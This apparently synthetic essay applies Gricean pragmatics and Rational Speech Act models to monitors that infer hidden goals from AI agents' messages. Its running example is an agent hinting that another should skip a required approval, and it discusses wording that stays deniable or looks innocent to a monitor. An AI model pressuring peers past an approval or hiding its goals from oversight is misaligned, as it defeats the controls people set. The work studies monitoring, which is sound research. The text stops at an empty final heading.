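# Inferring unstated goals from agent messages with formal models of pragmatic reasoning

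## How a message can convey a goal that it does not state

Pragmatics is the study of how people use words to convey more than the words literally mean. Philosophers and linguists developed it to explain ordinary conversation, in which speakers hint, phrase requests as remarks and leave out the obvious, and listeners usually understand them. The theory also applies to a practical problem in overseeing AI. Many organisations run AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks and send one another messages. Some also run a monitor, a program or person that reads these messages and flags some of them. An agent trying to get something it isn't allowed to have may never explicitly ask for it.

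Suppose one agent writes to another that can run a data export: "The export is still waiting for approval, and the client is waiting." The message could be a status report or a request to run the export without the approval, and the difference matters a good deal to whoever added the approval step. In what follows, a message's goal is the outcome its speaker wants it to bring about, whether or not the message states it. Saying that an AI agent "wants" an outcome means only that it chooses its words to bring that outcome about, not that it has feelings.

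### Grice on implied meaning

The usual starting point is a set of lectures the philosopher H. P. Grice gave at Harvard in 1967. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) separates what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the sentence, from what the speaker "implicates", or conveys without saying. A conversational implicature is an unsaid meaning that the listener can work out from the words, the context and the assumption that the speaker had a reason to say those words.

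Grice's cooperative principle is the assumption that people in a conversation make the contribution that its accepted purpose calls for at that stage. He divided it into four groups of maxims. Under quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs, and no more. Under quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Relation has the single maxim "be relevant", which Grice admitted hides a number of hard problems about what relevance is. Under manner, speakers should be clear, brief and orderly. Grice stated the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, but added that this was too narrow because people also talk to influence and direct what others do. This second use matters most for a monitor looking for hidden requests.

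The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives a simple example. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." She hasn't said that she isn't going, but Alan can infer it. Taken literally, her remark doesn't answer his question, yet he has no reason to think that she has stopped cooperating. The remark is relevant only if she believes that work will keep her away. She knows that Alan can see this, and she has done nothing to stop him from drawing the conclusion, so she means that she isn't going. Alan will normally understand her instantly, without going through these steps, but Grice insisted that a meaning is a conversational implicature only if an argument could replace the intuition.

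Grice also listed what the listener needs for the argument: the conventional meaning of the words, the principle and its maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of this and know that they do. The last item is a problem for a monitor, which may not know what the two parties share. Suppose that the agent receiving the export message can already see the approval queue. Then the first half of the message tells it nothing new, and the second half has no bearing on where the approval stands. To reconcile the message with Quantity and Relation, the receiver has to suppose that the sender thinks the receiver can do something about the delay. If the receiver can't see the queue, the message is informative and there is much less to explain. A monitor that doesn't know who can see the queue can't tell which of these inferences applies.

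Speakers can deliberately word a message so that one listener understands it and another doesn't. Grice describes two people talking in front of a child, where one speaks obscurely enough that the child won't understand but clearly enough that the partner will. If two agents share a history that a monitor lacks, the monitor may likewise miss what their messages convey.

Even with full knowledge of the context, the receiver cannot conclude from the message that the sender specifically means "skip the approval". The receiver could chase the approver, warn the client, get the files ready or run the export, and the message would make sense as a prompt for any of these. Grice held that when several suppositions would each make a remark cooperative, the speaker implicates the whole disjunction of them (this or that or the other), and the list may be open-ended.

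The encyclopedia entry raises a harder objection, that the same pattern of argument also "derives" meanings nobody intends. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all do, supposedly because a cooperative speaker would have made the stronger claim if it were true. But "Several athletes smoke" is also stronger, and nobody who says "some" is denying "several". The derivation looks sound mainly when we already know what the speaker meant. This is a serious problem for turning Grice's steps directly into a detector. The steps describe what a good interpretation has to explain, but a detector also needs a way to weigh candidate interpretations against each other.

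Speakers can also take back, or cancel, an implicature. If Barb had added "But I might be able to leave early", she would no longer have implied that she was missing the party, and she wouldn't have contradicted herself. Grice allowed for an implicature to be cancelled explicitly, by an added clause, or by the context alone. In the export case, adding "No need to do anything until it's approved" would cancel the implicature explicitly. The context would cancel it if the sender posted the same line to every agent on the hour as part of a routine summary.

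*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) defines implicature and cancellation in terms of probability. An utterance implicates a belief when, given the context, it makes that belief more probable than its negation in the common ground, meaning what the participants mutually take to be true. A follow-up cancels the implicature when it makes the belief less probable than it was before the follow-up. The definition is deliberately weak. If the export message made "the sender wants the approval skipped" 80% probable and a follow-up lowered that to 60%, the follow-up would count as a cancellation, though the suspicious reading would still be the likelier one. So a monitor shouldn't rule out the suspicious reading just because a follow-up cancels the implicature.

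Honest speakers use cancellation to clear up misunderstandings. It also lets dishonest speakers plausibly deny the implied meaning, because an innocent reading remains available.

### Searle on indirect speech acts

Barb's implicature was a piece of information, but the worrying reading of the export message is a request, an act that can succeed or fail depending on how the listener responds. The philosopher John Searle gave the classic account of such cases in a 1975 essay, reprinted as *Indirect speech acts* (1979). In these cases, the speaker means exactly what the sentence means and also something more. For example, an utterance can have the form of a statement when its main point is to make a request.

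*Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) sets out the theory with a diner who says, "This soup needs salt." The diner is asserting this and also asking a companion to pass the salt. Searle called the request the primary act and the assertion the secondary one, because the diner makes the request by way of the assertion. For this to work, the two must share the knowledge that they are at dinner, that the speaker has just tasted the soup, and that the salt is within the companion's reach. They must also rely on Grice's principles, relevance above all.

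Convention also helps, because English speakers routinely make requests by asking about ability, as in "Can you pass the salt?" A fairly crude filter could learn that "Can you run the export?" is a request. The sentence about the waiting client doesn't use a conventional form for requests, so a reader can find a request in it only by inference.

Clark points out that one remark can carry a chain of meanings, each depending on the one before. On the suspicious reading, the export message means roughly that the client is waiting, so the sender wants the export to go out now, so the receiver should run it with or without approval. A monitor could be right about the first two meanings and wrong about the third, since an agent that wants the export out quickly may still want the approval first.

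People with nothing to hide are still indirect, perhaps mainly out of politeness, according to Clark. "Loan me $100" presumes some authority over the other person, whereas "Can you loan me $100?" leaves them room to decline. A monitor should therefore be cautious about treating indirectness as suspicious in itself. Agents built from models of human writing have presumably picked up human manners, and most of their hints will be ordinary courtesy.

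Clark studied replies, which a monitor might otherwise overlook as evidence. In five experiments, callers telephoned 950 local merchants with ordinary requests for information. The results supported a model in which listeners decide whether a speaker meant the literal question seriously or only as a formality. Asked "Do you know what time it is?", a cooperative listener can say "Yes, I do, it's six" or just "It's six", but not just "Yes, I do", because an expected reply has to address the final meaning in the chain, here the request for the time. The export case is roughly similar. If the receiver replies "Running it now", it took the message as a request to run the export. "Thanks, noted" is harder to interpret, since the receiver may have seen only a status report, or may have noticed the hint and declined to act on it. A reply is direct evidence only of what the receiver understood, which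 may differ from what the sender meant.

### What was meant, what the speaker wants, and by what means

So far we have discussed how to infer what the sender meant. Inferring what the sender wants is a separate step, and inferring whether the sender has a hidden motive is another. Each needs its own evidence, though it is easy to assume that one follows from the last.

In Grice's account, a speaker implicates something only if the speaker thinks the listener can work it out. An agent can have a goal without expecting the listener to work it out. Suppose the sending agent wants the export to go out before an audit and falsely writes, "The approval came through this morning." The agent has quietly violated Grice's maxim of Quality, but it has not implied a request to break a rule. Grice noted that quiet violations are liable to mislead, whereas blatant ones prompt the listener to look for an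 implied meaning. A monitor that recovered implicatures perfectly would find nothing wrong with this message, because the agent hid its goal without implying it.

Implied requests are probably harmless far more often than not. "The client is waiting" may imply "please remind the approver", which is what a good colleague would ask, so an implied request does not by itself show misconduct. Cancellation also shows that what a sender means can differ from what it wants. A sender that adds "but don't do anything yet" has withdrawn the request, but may want the outcome as much as before.

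Whether the sender is using manipulative means is a separate question, and definitions of manipulation are disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer an influential version of the first, defining manipulation as hidden influence. That definition would suit a monitor looking for hidden goals, but it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss and commonly called manipulative. A teenager who nags for a new phone, for example, has an entirely transparent goal. The political theorist Gregory Whitfield loosens the definition to require only that the manipulator's intentions be deniable, but the encyclopedia entry questions whether this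 covers nagging either.

In the export case, how to judge the message depends largely on facts outside it. If a client is waiting, mentioning it gives the receiver a relevant reason to hurry. If there is no client, mentioning one is trickery. If this is the sender's fifteenth such message in an hour, it starts to look like pressure. But if the sender wrongly believes that a client is waiting, theorists of the trickery school disagree about which standard to apply. Some ask whether the sender thinks the reason is a bad one, and others ask whether it is a bad one. A monitor's designers would have to pick one of these standards, and the first requires knowing what the sender believed.

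### What a monitor sees and produces

A monitor has access to the text of a message, and may also have access to the identities of the sender and receiver, earlier messages, each agent's instructions, and what the receiver did next. A content-based monitor uses only the text, without the speaker's incentives, history or later actions. An automated monitor typically scores how strongly a message suggests the suspected goal. Its operators set a threshold, and the monitor flags any message that scores above it for review by a person or a further check. Lowering the threshold catches more of the messages that convey the goal but also flags more that do not.

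Three quantities describe how informative such a flag is. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a message is if the speaker has the suspected goal than if not. If agents trying to get an approval skipped write something like the export message 6 times in every 100, and other agents do so 2 times in 100, the ratio is three, and the message is modest evidence of the goal. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent messages that the monitor flags. If it flags every message of this kind and nothing else, the rate is 2%, which would produce 20,000 false alarms a day in a system that carries a million innocent messages a day. The base rate is the share of all messages that come from a speaker with the suspected goal. When it is very low, most of even a good monitor's flags can be mistaken.

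A careful speaker would aim for a likelihood ratio close to one, since a message with a ratio of one is no evidence either way. Innocent agents often write about waiting clients, and the more often they do, the closer the ratio for such a message falls to one.

### Three views of what a monitor should do

One view is that the monitor should model the speaker explicitly, by specifying the goals a speaker might have and how each would affect its choice of words, and then reasoning backwards from the words to the goal. Rational Speech Act (RSA) models work this way, and *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents them as a formal version of Grice's idea. A second view is that the monitor should give the message and its context to a language model and let it judge what the speaker meant, because no one can write down in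 advance all the background knowledge that interpretation needs. A third, sceptical view is that a speaker who wants deniability can always find words that an innocent speaker would also use, so judging messages by their content fails in the cases that matter most.

Which of these is right depends largely on how reliably language models recover implied meaning and how well they detect motives. A model could recover the implied meaning correctly and still get the motive wrong. Even if a model did both very well, we would still need to decide when an inferred goal is strong enough evidence to act on.

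## The case for Bayesian models when speakers cooperate

If someone walks past two open cafés to reach a third, an onlooker who asks what goal would make the detour sensible can guess that the third has something the others lack. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning because it reverses the usual reasoning from goal to action. Michael Frank, Noah Goodman, Michael Franke, Joshua Tenenbaum and Tan Zhi-Xuan, among others, think that listeners do much the same with words. A message is an action that the speaker chose for its effect, so a listener can infer the goal behind it.

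The idea is older than its Bayesian form. In *Rationality, Cooperation and Conversational Implicature*, an early paper on programs that recognise a speaker's plan, the hearer infers a plan and a goal from the utterance, then checks whether a more efficient plan would have reached the same goal. If so, the speaker probably had a further goal, such as avoiding a subject. The Bayesian version adds a way to quantify how much more probable one goal is than another, which Grice's steps lack.

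### The Rational Speech Act model

Frank and Goodman published the basic RSA model in 2012. It describes a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a much simpler listener. Let s be a state of the world that the speaker might want to convey, and u an utterance. The simplest listener, L0, takes words literally:

L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × true(u, s)

Here P(s) is the prior, the probability of the state before anyone spoke, and true(u, s) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we compute the right-hand side for every state and then scale the results to add up to one. In effect, L0 only rules out the states in which the utterance would be false.

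The speaker, S1, chooses words by their effect on L0:

S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(s | u) − cost(u)])

The part in square brackets is the speaker utility, which an RSA speaker tries to maximise. It rises with the probability L0 would give the true state and falls with the cost of the utterance, which modellers often base on its length. The number α sets how reliably the speaker picks the utterance with the highest utility. A speaker with a large α nearly always picks it, and one with an α near zero picks almost at random among the true utterances.

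The pragmatic listener, L1, then uses Bayes' rule to reason back from the words to the state:

L1(s | u) ∝ S1(u | s) × P(s)

In one example, a speaker can say only "Some athletes smoke" or "All athletes smoke", and either some but not all athletes smoke or all of them do. The two states have equal priors, α is 1 and utterance costs are ignored. "Some" is true in both states, so L0 gives each a probability of 0.5. "All" is true only in the second, so L0 gives that state a probability of 1. With these settings, S1 chooses utterances in proportion to L0's probabilities. A speaker who knows that not all athletes smoke can only say "some". A speaker who knows that all of them smoke weighs "some" at 0.5 against "all" at 1, and so says "some" a third of the time. When L1 hears "some", it therefore gives the two states weights of 1 and 1/3, so the probability of "some but not all" is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3)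 = 0.75.

This puts numbers on Grice's argument. As Scontras and colleagues point out, a listener can draw the inference and still believe the opposite. If L1 had started out 90% sure that all athletes smoke, hearing "some" would raise the probability of "some but not all" from 10% to 25%, leaving "all" more likely. A monitor will often be in this position, because most agents presumably pursue permitted goals.

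The model can also account for what the speaker knows. Someone who has seen only a plate of crumbs might say "John ate some of the pizza" without knowing whether he ate all of it. In experiments by Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller, described by Scontras and colleagues, people inferred "not all" less often when the speaker had seen less.

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker formula splits into three factors, for truth, informativeness and economy, and match these to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. That leaves out Relation, the maxim that mattered most in the example of Barb and her party. The formula only rewards a speaker for conveying s, so the modeller has to decide what s is about. If s covers only whether Barb has to work, L1 will never infer anything about the party. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025), which tries to express relevance in probabilistic terms,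 raises a related doubt about whether an RSA-style model built for one type of implicature extends to the full range. It considers measuring how far an utterance changes the listener's beliefs over a chosen set of propositions, which seems reasonable but still requires someone to choose the set.

### Inferring the goal along with the facts

In the basic model, the speaker's only aim is to inform. Other RSA models allow several possible aims and let the listener infer which one the speaker had. Suppose someone says that they paid "a million dollars" for a coffee. They could be reporting the price or conveying annoyance. Because the literal price is absurd, an RSA listener who considers both aims concludes that the coffee cost more than usual, though far less than a million dollars, and that the speaker's aim was to complain.

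Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, apply the same idea to politeness. Their first-level speaker balances informing the listener against being kind, with a weight φ between 0 and 1:

S1(u | s, φ) ∝ exp(α × [φ × log L0(s | u) + (1 − φ) × value(u) − cost(u)])

Here value(u) is how good the news would be for the listener, on average, if they took the utterance literally. At φ = 1 the speaker cares only about informing, and at φ = 0 only about kindness. The listener doesn't know φ, and so infers it together with the facts:

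L1(s, φ | u) ∝ S1(u | s, φ) × P(s) × P(φ)

In a simplified case, a poem is either good, which is worth 1 to the poet, or bad, which is worth 0. A critic says "It was good" or "It was bad", and is either wholly honest (φ = 1) or wholly kind (φ = 0). Every combination of poem and critic is equally likely at the start, α is 1 and there are no utterance costs. The honest critic always tells the truth, while the kind critic says "It was good" 73% of the time, regardless of the poem's quality. A poet who hears "It was good" should infer that the poem was good with probability 0.70 and that the critic is kind with probability 0.59. "It was bad" is more informative about both the poem and the critic. A poet who hears it should infer that the poem was bad with probability 0.83 and that the critic is honest with probability 0.65. If the poet already knows that the poem was bad, "It was good" can only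 have come from the kind critic.

I think this last case is the most useful one for a monitor.

 

A monitor can't separate the facts from the sender's goal using the message alone, but checking the facts independently helps. For example, if a sender mentions that a client is waiting, the monitor will probably learn more about why by looking up whether that is true than by rereading the message.

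To test their model, Yoon and colleagues gave 202 people stories in which Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Each story gave Ann's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and her aim, which was to be informative, kind or both. Participants chose her reply from eight options, such as "It was terrible" and "It wasn't bad". When the poem was bad and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, they tended to choose negations like "It wasn't terrible". To explain this, Yoon and colleagues needed to model a speaker who also cares which aims the listener will attribute to her. Their full model accounted for 97% of the variance in people's choices, compared with 83% for a model in which Ann only wants to inform.

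The fit is impressive, but it is mostly evidence about speakers. The participants knew Ann's aim when they chose her words, whereas a monitor has to infer the aim from the words. The fitted weights are also hard to interpret as labels for goals. The weight on informing was 0.36 both when Ann wanted only to be informative and when she also wanted to be kind. The two aims differed in the weight on kindness and in how kind she wanted to seem, so a monitor that estimated only the weight on informing would have missed the difference.

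### Combining words with actions

The same Bayesian reasoning can combine agents' messages with their actions. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, studied an outside observer who watches a human and a robot work together in a maze. The human wants one of four coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, and the robot can fetch keys and open doors. At the start, the human gives the robot an instruction, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The instruction specifies the action but not the gem, so the observer has to infer which gem the human wants.

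The model starts with equal priors on the four gems and works out a plan for reaching each one. It then asks how probable the instruction and each later action would be under that plan:

P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | plan) × P(action 1 | plan) × P(action 2 | plan) × …

To interpret the words, the model picks out the steps of the plan that the robot would need to hear about, and a language model (GPT-3) estimates how likely someone would be to describe those steps in those words. To interpret the actions, the model assumes that the pair usually act efficiently but sometimes make mistakes. In one maze, the human could walk straight to the green gem, and the red gem was nearer to a red door. A request to unlock the blue door therefore suggested that the goal was the yellow or the blue gem, and both the model and the human judges inferred this before anyone had moved.

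Ying and colleagues tested 20 such scenes on 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions and half of whom saw only the movements. The model's probabilities correlated with the average human judgement at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. Before any movement, people who had read the instruction gave the true goal a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for those who hadn't. The model's probabilities were 0.64 and 0.25. By the end of a scene, the instruction made almost no difference because everyone had seen where the human was going. This suggests that words help a monitor mainly by revealing the goal earlier than actions do. The agents' later actions may also reveal it, but the export may already have gone out by then.

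A follow-up by Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, used harder scenes in which the instructions were often ambiguous. On average, their system gave the true goal a probability of 0.74 when it used both words and actions, 0.55 with words alone and 0.31 with actions alone. Human judges averaged 0.67. A monitor that sees only the text would presumably lose a good deal of accuracy in the same way.

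According to the 2024 paper, an outside observer should count both agents' actions as evidence, but an assistant should not count its own. Otherwise a robot that hasn't moved yet might conclude that the human wants something that needs no help. A monitor that only reads messages is an outside observer, but it becomes a participant once it starts holding messages back. It then shouldn't treat a receiver's inaction as a sign that the message was innocent.

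Both systems assume that the two agents share a goal and a plan. Ying and colleagues admit that this is peculiar, since partners who already shared a plan wouldn't need to discuss it, but they defend it as a useful approximation. It fits a maze with a helpful robot well enough, but it fits the export case less well because the sender may be trying to recruit a receiver that doesn't share its goal.

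### The export message in a cooperative model

We can apply plain RSA to the message "The export is still waiting for approval, and the client is waiting." We assume that the sender wants either to learn the status of the approval or to get the export run without approval, and that it can send one of three messages. The question "Has the approval come through?" fits only the first goal, the open request "Please run the export now" fits only the second, and the remark about the client fits both. We can use the same formulas, with goals in place of states and "fits" in place of "true".

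With equal priors, L0 assigns probability 1 to the goal of getting the status after the question, probability 1 to the goal of having the export run after the open request, and 0.5 to each after the remark. With α at 1 and equal costs, a sender with the status goal asks the question two-thirds of the time, and a sender with the export goal makes the open request two-thirds of the time. Both make the remark the other third of the time, so L1 also assigns 0.5 to each goal after the remark.

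Under the cooperative model, the remark is not evidence for either goal, because the likelihood ratio is exactly one. Changing α makes no difference, since it changes both senders' behaviour equally. Changing the prior doesn't help either, as L1's posterior will still equal the prior. This result follows from the assumption of cooperation. A cooperative speaker with either goal has a clearer message available and usually sends it, so the remark is equally unlikely under both goals. It would be evidence for the second goal only if a sender with that goal had a special reason to avoid the open request, such as not wanting the monitor to see it, and a purely cooperative model can't represent such a reason.

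Achimova, Franke and Butz (2025), in *The alignment model of indirect communication*, observe that the plain Rational Speech Act (RSA) model doesn't cover speakers who are indirect for social reasons. They add a speaker who is unsure whether the listener agrees, and a listener who takes the previous turn into account. For example, if Bo calls an election result "interesting", Bo probably dislikes it if Alex has just called it "amazing", but probably likes it if Alex has just called it "awful". Three behavioural experiments supported the model's general predictions.

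The previous turn could also break the tie in the export case. If the receiver had just asked why the files were late, the remark would be an answer. If it had just said that it couldn't run the export without approval, the same remark would look much more like pressure.

### What the modeller has to supply

The result of 0.5 depended on which messages were on the list, and changing the list changes the result even when the message sent and what we know about the sender stay the same. If we remove the open request, perhaps because the sender's instructions forbid such requests, a sender that wants the export run can only make the remark. L1 then gives that goal a probability of 0.75. If we put the open request back and remove the question, the probability is 0.25.

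The textbook example is just as fragile. If "some but not all" is added to the list of utterances, the probability that "some" means "some but not all" falls from 0.75 to 0.5, because a speaker who meant that could now have said it outright. Giving the longer phrase a cost of 1 raises the probability to 0.63. The result therefore depends on which utterances are listed and what costs they are given, and the formulas don't determine either. This is essentially the same problem the encyclopedia raises about "several".

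According to Scontras and colleagues, RSA modellers have no settled best practice for choosing the alternatives. An experimenter can fix the list in a laboratory. Yoon and colleagues did this with eight replies, but they acknowledge that real speakers have potentially infinite options. A language model could propose the alternatives. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, but they struggled to get smaller models to produce a set that covered the full range of meanings.

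The list of goals raises a similar problem. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested goal inference in a simulated computer network, where an agent had one of 20 possible goals, each a set of attacks on up to ten servers. Halfway through the agent's actions, the method ranked the true goal first in 87% of cases. This is encouraging for intrusion detection, but the method was choosing from a list that contained the true goal. If a real agent's goal isn't on the list, the model will divide its probability among the wrong goals and may give one of them a high probability.

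Priors are easier to get for everyday matters than for hidden motives. To model remarks about the price of a coffee, researchers can ask people how likely various prices are, but nobody can run the same survey on how often an agent wants to skip an approval. Scontras and colleagues say that the value of α generally has no direct theoretical interpretation, so modellers usually fit it to data. The value still matters, because raising α from 1 to 4 in the "some" example moves the answer from 0.75 to 0.94, which could easily push a message over a monitor's threshold.

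### Speakers who don't reason like people

RSA modellers often use one α for every speaker, but listeners seem to adjust to each speaker. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2025), people interpreted messages in a game with coloured shapes. In a typical round, the message was "red", and both a square and a triangle were red. The sender could have said "triangle" but not "square", so a listener who thinks this through should favour the square.

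Participants spread 100 points over the objects to show which one they thought the sender meant. They gave the red square an average of 70.8 points when they believed the sender was an adult and 57.3 when they believed the sender was a four-year-old. In a larger second experiment, which dropped a cover story about children talking to an alien, the averages were 70.7 and 62.2. An intermediate version that described the child in words, without a picture, produced no clear effect, so people may need help to keep the speaker in mind.

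Mayn and colleagues model this with a weight λ, the listener's confidence that the speaker chooses the best message rather than any true one. The listener assigns the square a probability of 2 ÷ (3 − λ), which is 1 for a listener who fully trusts the speaker's reasoning and 2/3 for one who doesn't trust it at all. But the averages for the child speaker were below 2/3, the formula's minimum. Many participants seem to have split their points evenly between the two red objects without reasoning about the speaker. So there is fairly good evidence that people adjust, but weaker evidence that they do it the way this model describes.

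Mayn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which listeners trusted native speakers less for saying too little but were more forgiving of non-native speakers, presumably because they attributed it to limited proficiency. A monitor that assumes every agent words its messages carefully will find hidden meaning in clumsy ones, but if it assumes that agents are clumsy, it will dismiss a careful agent's omissions as mistakes.

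In a 2020 study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, goal inference could become much less accurate when the method used the wrong model of how the agent planned. In one task, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Three-quarters of the way through, the method ranked the right word first 87% of the time when the agent planned as the method assumed, but only 43% of the time when the agent used a much cruder planning rule. Part of this drop occurred because the cruder planner behaved almost randomly, which would make its goal hard for anyone to infer. The figure was 73% on data from five human volunteers, so the method can tolerate some mismatch.

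Murthy and colleagues fitted the politeness model to language models available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early 2025, using much the same stories about cakes and poems. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the fitted weights in predictable directions, but much further than they shift people's. Across instructions, the weight on informing roughly followed the human pattern, but the weights on kindness and self-presentation didn't. Models that reasoned before answering also projected more concern for informing than models that didn't, so a monitor's settings might need to change whenever an agent's reasoning budget does.

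The exaggerated response to instructions is mildly good news for monitoring, since an agent whose prompt gives it a goal may show that goal more plainly than a person would. But the models in this study had no reason to hide anything, and newer models may behave differently. Murthy and colleagues also warn that the goals in a model of human politeness may not be the ones that best describe a language model. A monitor built on human weights could therefore misjudge both how strongly an agent holds a goal and which goals to look for. One remedy would be to give agents known goals, collect the messages they write and fit the speaker model to those messages. This would replace the human α and weights with ones measured from agents, but only for the goals tested.

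## The case for Bayesian models when speakers have their own interests

In the cooperative model, the export remark was not evidence for either goal because a sender who wanted the export run had no reason to avoid asking for it openly, but a real sender may well have such a reason. Grice derived implicatures from the assumption that speakers cooperate, and in plain RSA every speaker aims only to inform the listener. Critics object that speakers who are bargaining, bluffing or hiding something break this assumption, and that a listener who relies on it then has no grounds for inferring anything.

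### Implicature without cooperation

Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, make the objection precise with the testimony of a witness named Bronston. When a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." His answer was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account there.

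Grice's theory explains the implied "no" roughly as follows. The lawyer wanted to know about Bronston's own accounts. A cooperative witness adopts that aim and tries to give a true and complete answer. Bronston mentioned only the company, so he must have had no account of his own to mention. But if the lawyer already has evidence of a personal account, the lawyer knows that Bronston isn't trying to give a true and complete answer, and this inference fails. According to Asher and Lascarides, the theory then predicts that the reply is no closer to an answer than "I'm six feet tall" would be. Yet competent speakers still hear it as a "no", even if they don't believe it. Assuming only that the reply is relevant doesn't explain this, since a mere comment on the question would be relevant too.

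Asher and Lascarides conclude that a speaker needs only "rhetorical cooperativity", which means making the kind of reply a fully cooperative speaker would make, whatever their actual goals. The implicature still arises, but it may no longer be "safe", meaning that listeners can't rely on the speaker being publicly committed to it. Bronston could plausibly deny having committed himself, and the US Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction.

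Other philosophers and linguists keep more of Grice's theory. *Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on an earlier paper by the same pair, argues that people have to cooperate linguistically even when their other preferences conflict. Berstler (2025) argues in *The Grice Is Right* that Grice should have assumed only that speakers aim to appear to be cooperating.

The cooperative model is still useful under all three positions. A misleading speaker relies on the listener to assume that the speaker is cooperative, so a monitor can use the cooperative model to work out what the message conveys. The monitor also needs a model of the speaker's interests to decide whether to believe the message and to infer what the speaker wants.

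RSA can supply one if we change the speaker utility. In the earlier example, a listener who heard "Some athletes smoke" assigned a probability of 0.75 to "some but not all". A speaker who knows that all of them smoke and wants to hide it should therefore say "some", which is true but leaves the listener 75% confident that not all of them smoke.

### Speakers who argue for a side

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the speaker a state s* that it wants the listener to believe in, which may differ from the true state s:

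S1(u | s, s*) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(s | u) + β × log L0(s* | u)])

The first term is the familiar reward for conveying the truth. The second is the persuasive utility, which rises with the probability that a literal listener would give to s*. The number β measures the speaker's bias. At β = 0 the persuasive term disappears and we are back to plain RSA without message costs. The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule as before, but now to a speaker with an agenda:

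L1(s | u, s*, β) ∝ S1(u | s, s*, β) × P(s)

Bayesian models that account for a speaker's interests can explain the "weak evidence effect", in which a weak argument for a conclusion makes people believe it less. Suppose a prosecutor calls a single witness, who has only circumstantial evidence. Taken at face value, the testimony should make a guilty verdict slightly more likely. But a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have used it, so a juror may reasonably conclude that none exists and lean towards innocence.

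Barnett and colleagues tested this with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each shows the judge one of them. One contestant gets a reward if the judge decides "longer" and the other if the judge decides "shorter", and the judge knows this. Neither contestant can lie, since they have to show a real stick.

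Suppose stick lengths are whole inches and the "longer" contestant shows a 6-inch stick. Before seeing it, the judge should put the chance of an average above 5 at about 47%, which is below half because the average can be exactly 5. If the contestant picked at random, the chance rises to 54%. If the contestant always shows the longest stick, no other stick can be longer than 6 inches, and the chance falls to about 3%. Values of β between these extremes give intermediate results. In the simulations by Barnett and colleagues, a judge who expected very strong bias lowered the estimate even after seeing an 8-inch stick.

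In the experiment, 723 people first said which stick they expected each contestant to show from a set of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. They then acted as judge and reported their belief on a scale where 50 was neutral. Two-thirds of them expected contestants to show their strongest stick. Weak evidence (a stick one inch from the midpoint) lowered these people's average belief in the contestant's side to 34.7. The other third expected contestants to hold something back, and their average after the same evidence was 50.1. An earlier sample of 708 people showed much the same pattern.

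The difference between the groups is good evidence that expectations about the speaker matter, though it is only a correlation. People who expected the strongest stick might also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they think, although both groups did about equally well on checks of attention and consistency. The comparison of models is less decisive, because the best version of the persuasive model, with a fitted β of 2.26, beat a rival in which judges have a minimum standard for evidence by only about 3 points on a measure with standard errors of about 9.

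The same reasoning applies to the export message if we treat it as an argument for hurrying. A sender who wanted the files exported and had a manager's permission would presumably have mentioned the permission. If the sender mentions only a waiting client, the monitor should assign a lower probability to anyone having given permission.

That inference is about the facts and assumes the monitor already knows which side the sender is on. Barnett and colleagues also describe a listener who doesn't know β and infers it together with the facts. Suppose a contestant is either neutral and shows a random stick, or biased towards "longer" and always shows the longest. At least one of the five sticks is 9 inches long in 45% of sets, but a random stick is that long only 11% of the time, so a 9-inch stick is about four times as probable from the biased contestant. A 6-inch stick is 0.7 times as probable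 from the biased contestant, so it is slight evidence of neutrality.

A biased contestant who understands this has a reason to hold back the longest stick. Some participants seem to have thought this way, and one wrote of choosing a stick "just enough to seem less obvious". Barnett and colleagues modelled this speaker by adding a penalty for appearing biased, which slightly improved the fit to people's judgements. An agent that knows it is being monitored has a similar reason to avoid appearing biased.

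A judge who saw many sticks from the same contestant could do better. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) models speakers who never lie but choose which truths to tell, such as a drug company's investigator who reports that some patients improved without adding that most didn't. Listeners who assumed the speaker meant to inform them learned quickly from honest speakers but were easy to persuade. Vigilant listeners considered what else the speaker could have said, and they recovered the truth more accurately, even from purely persuasive speakers. But they took longer to do so, which is a problem when the export may go out after a single message.

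### Speakers with known incentives

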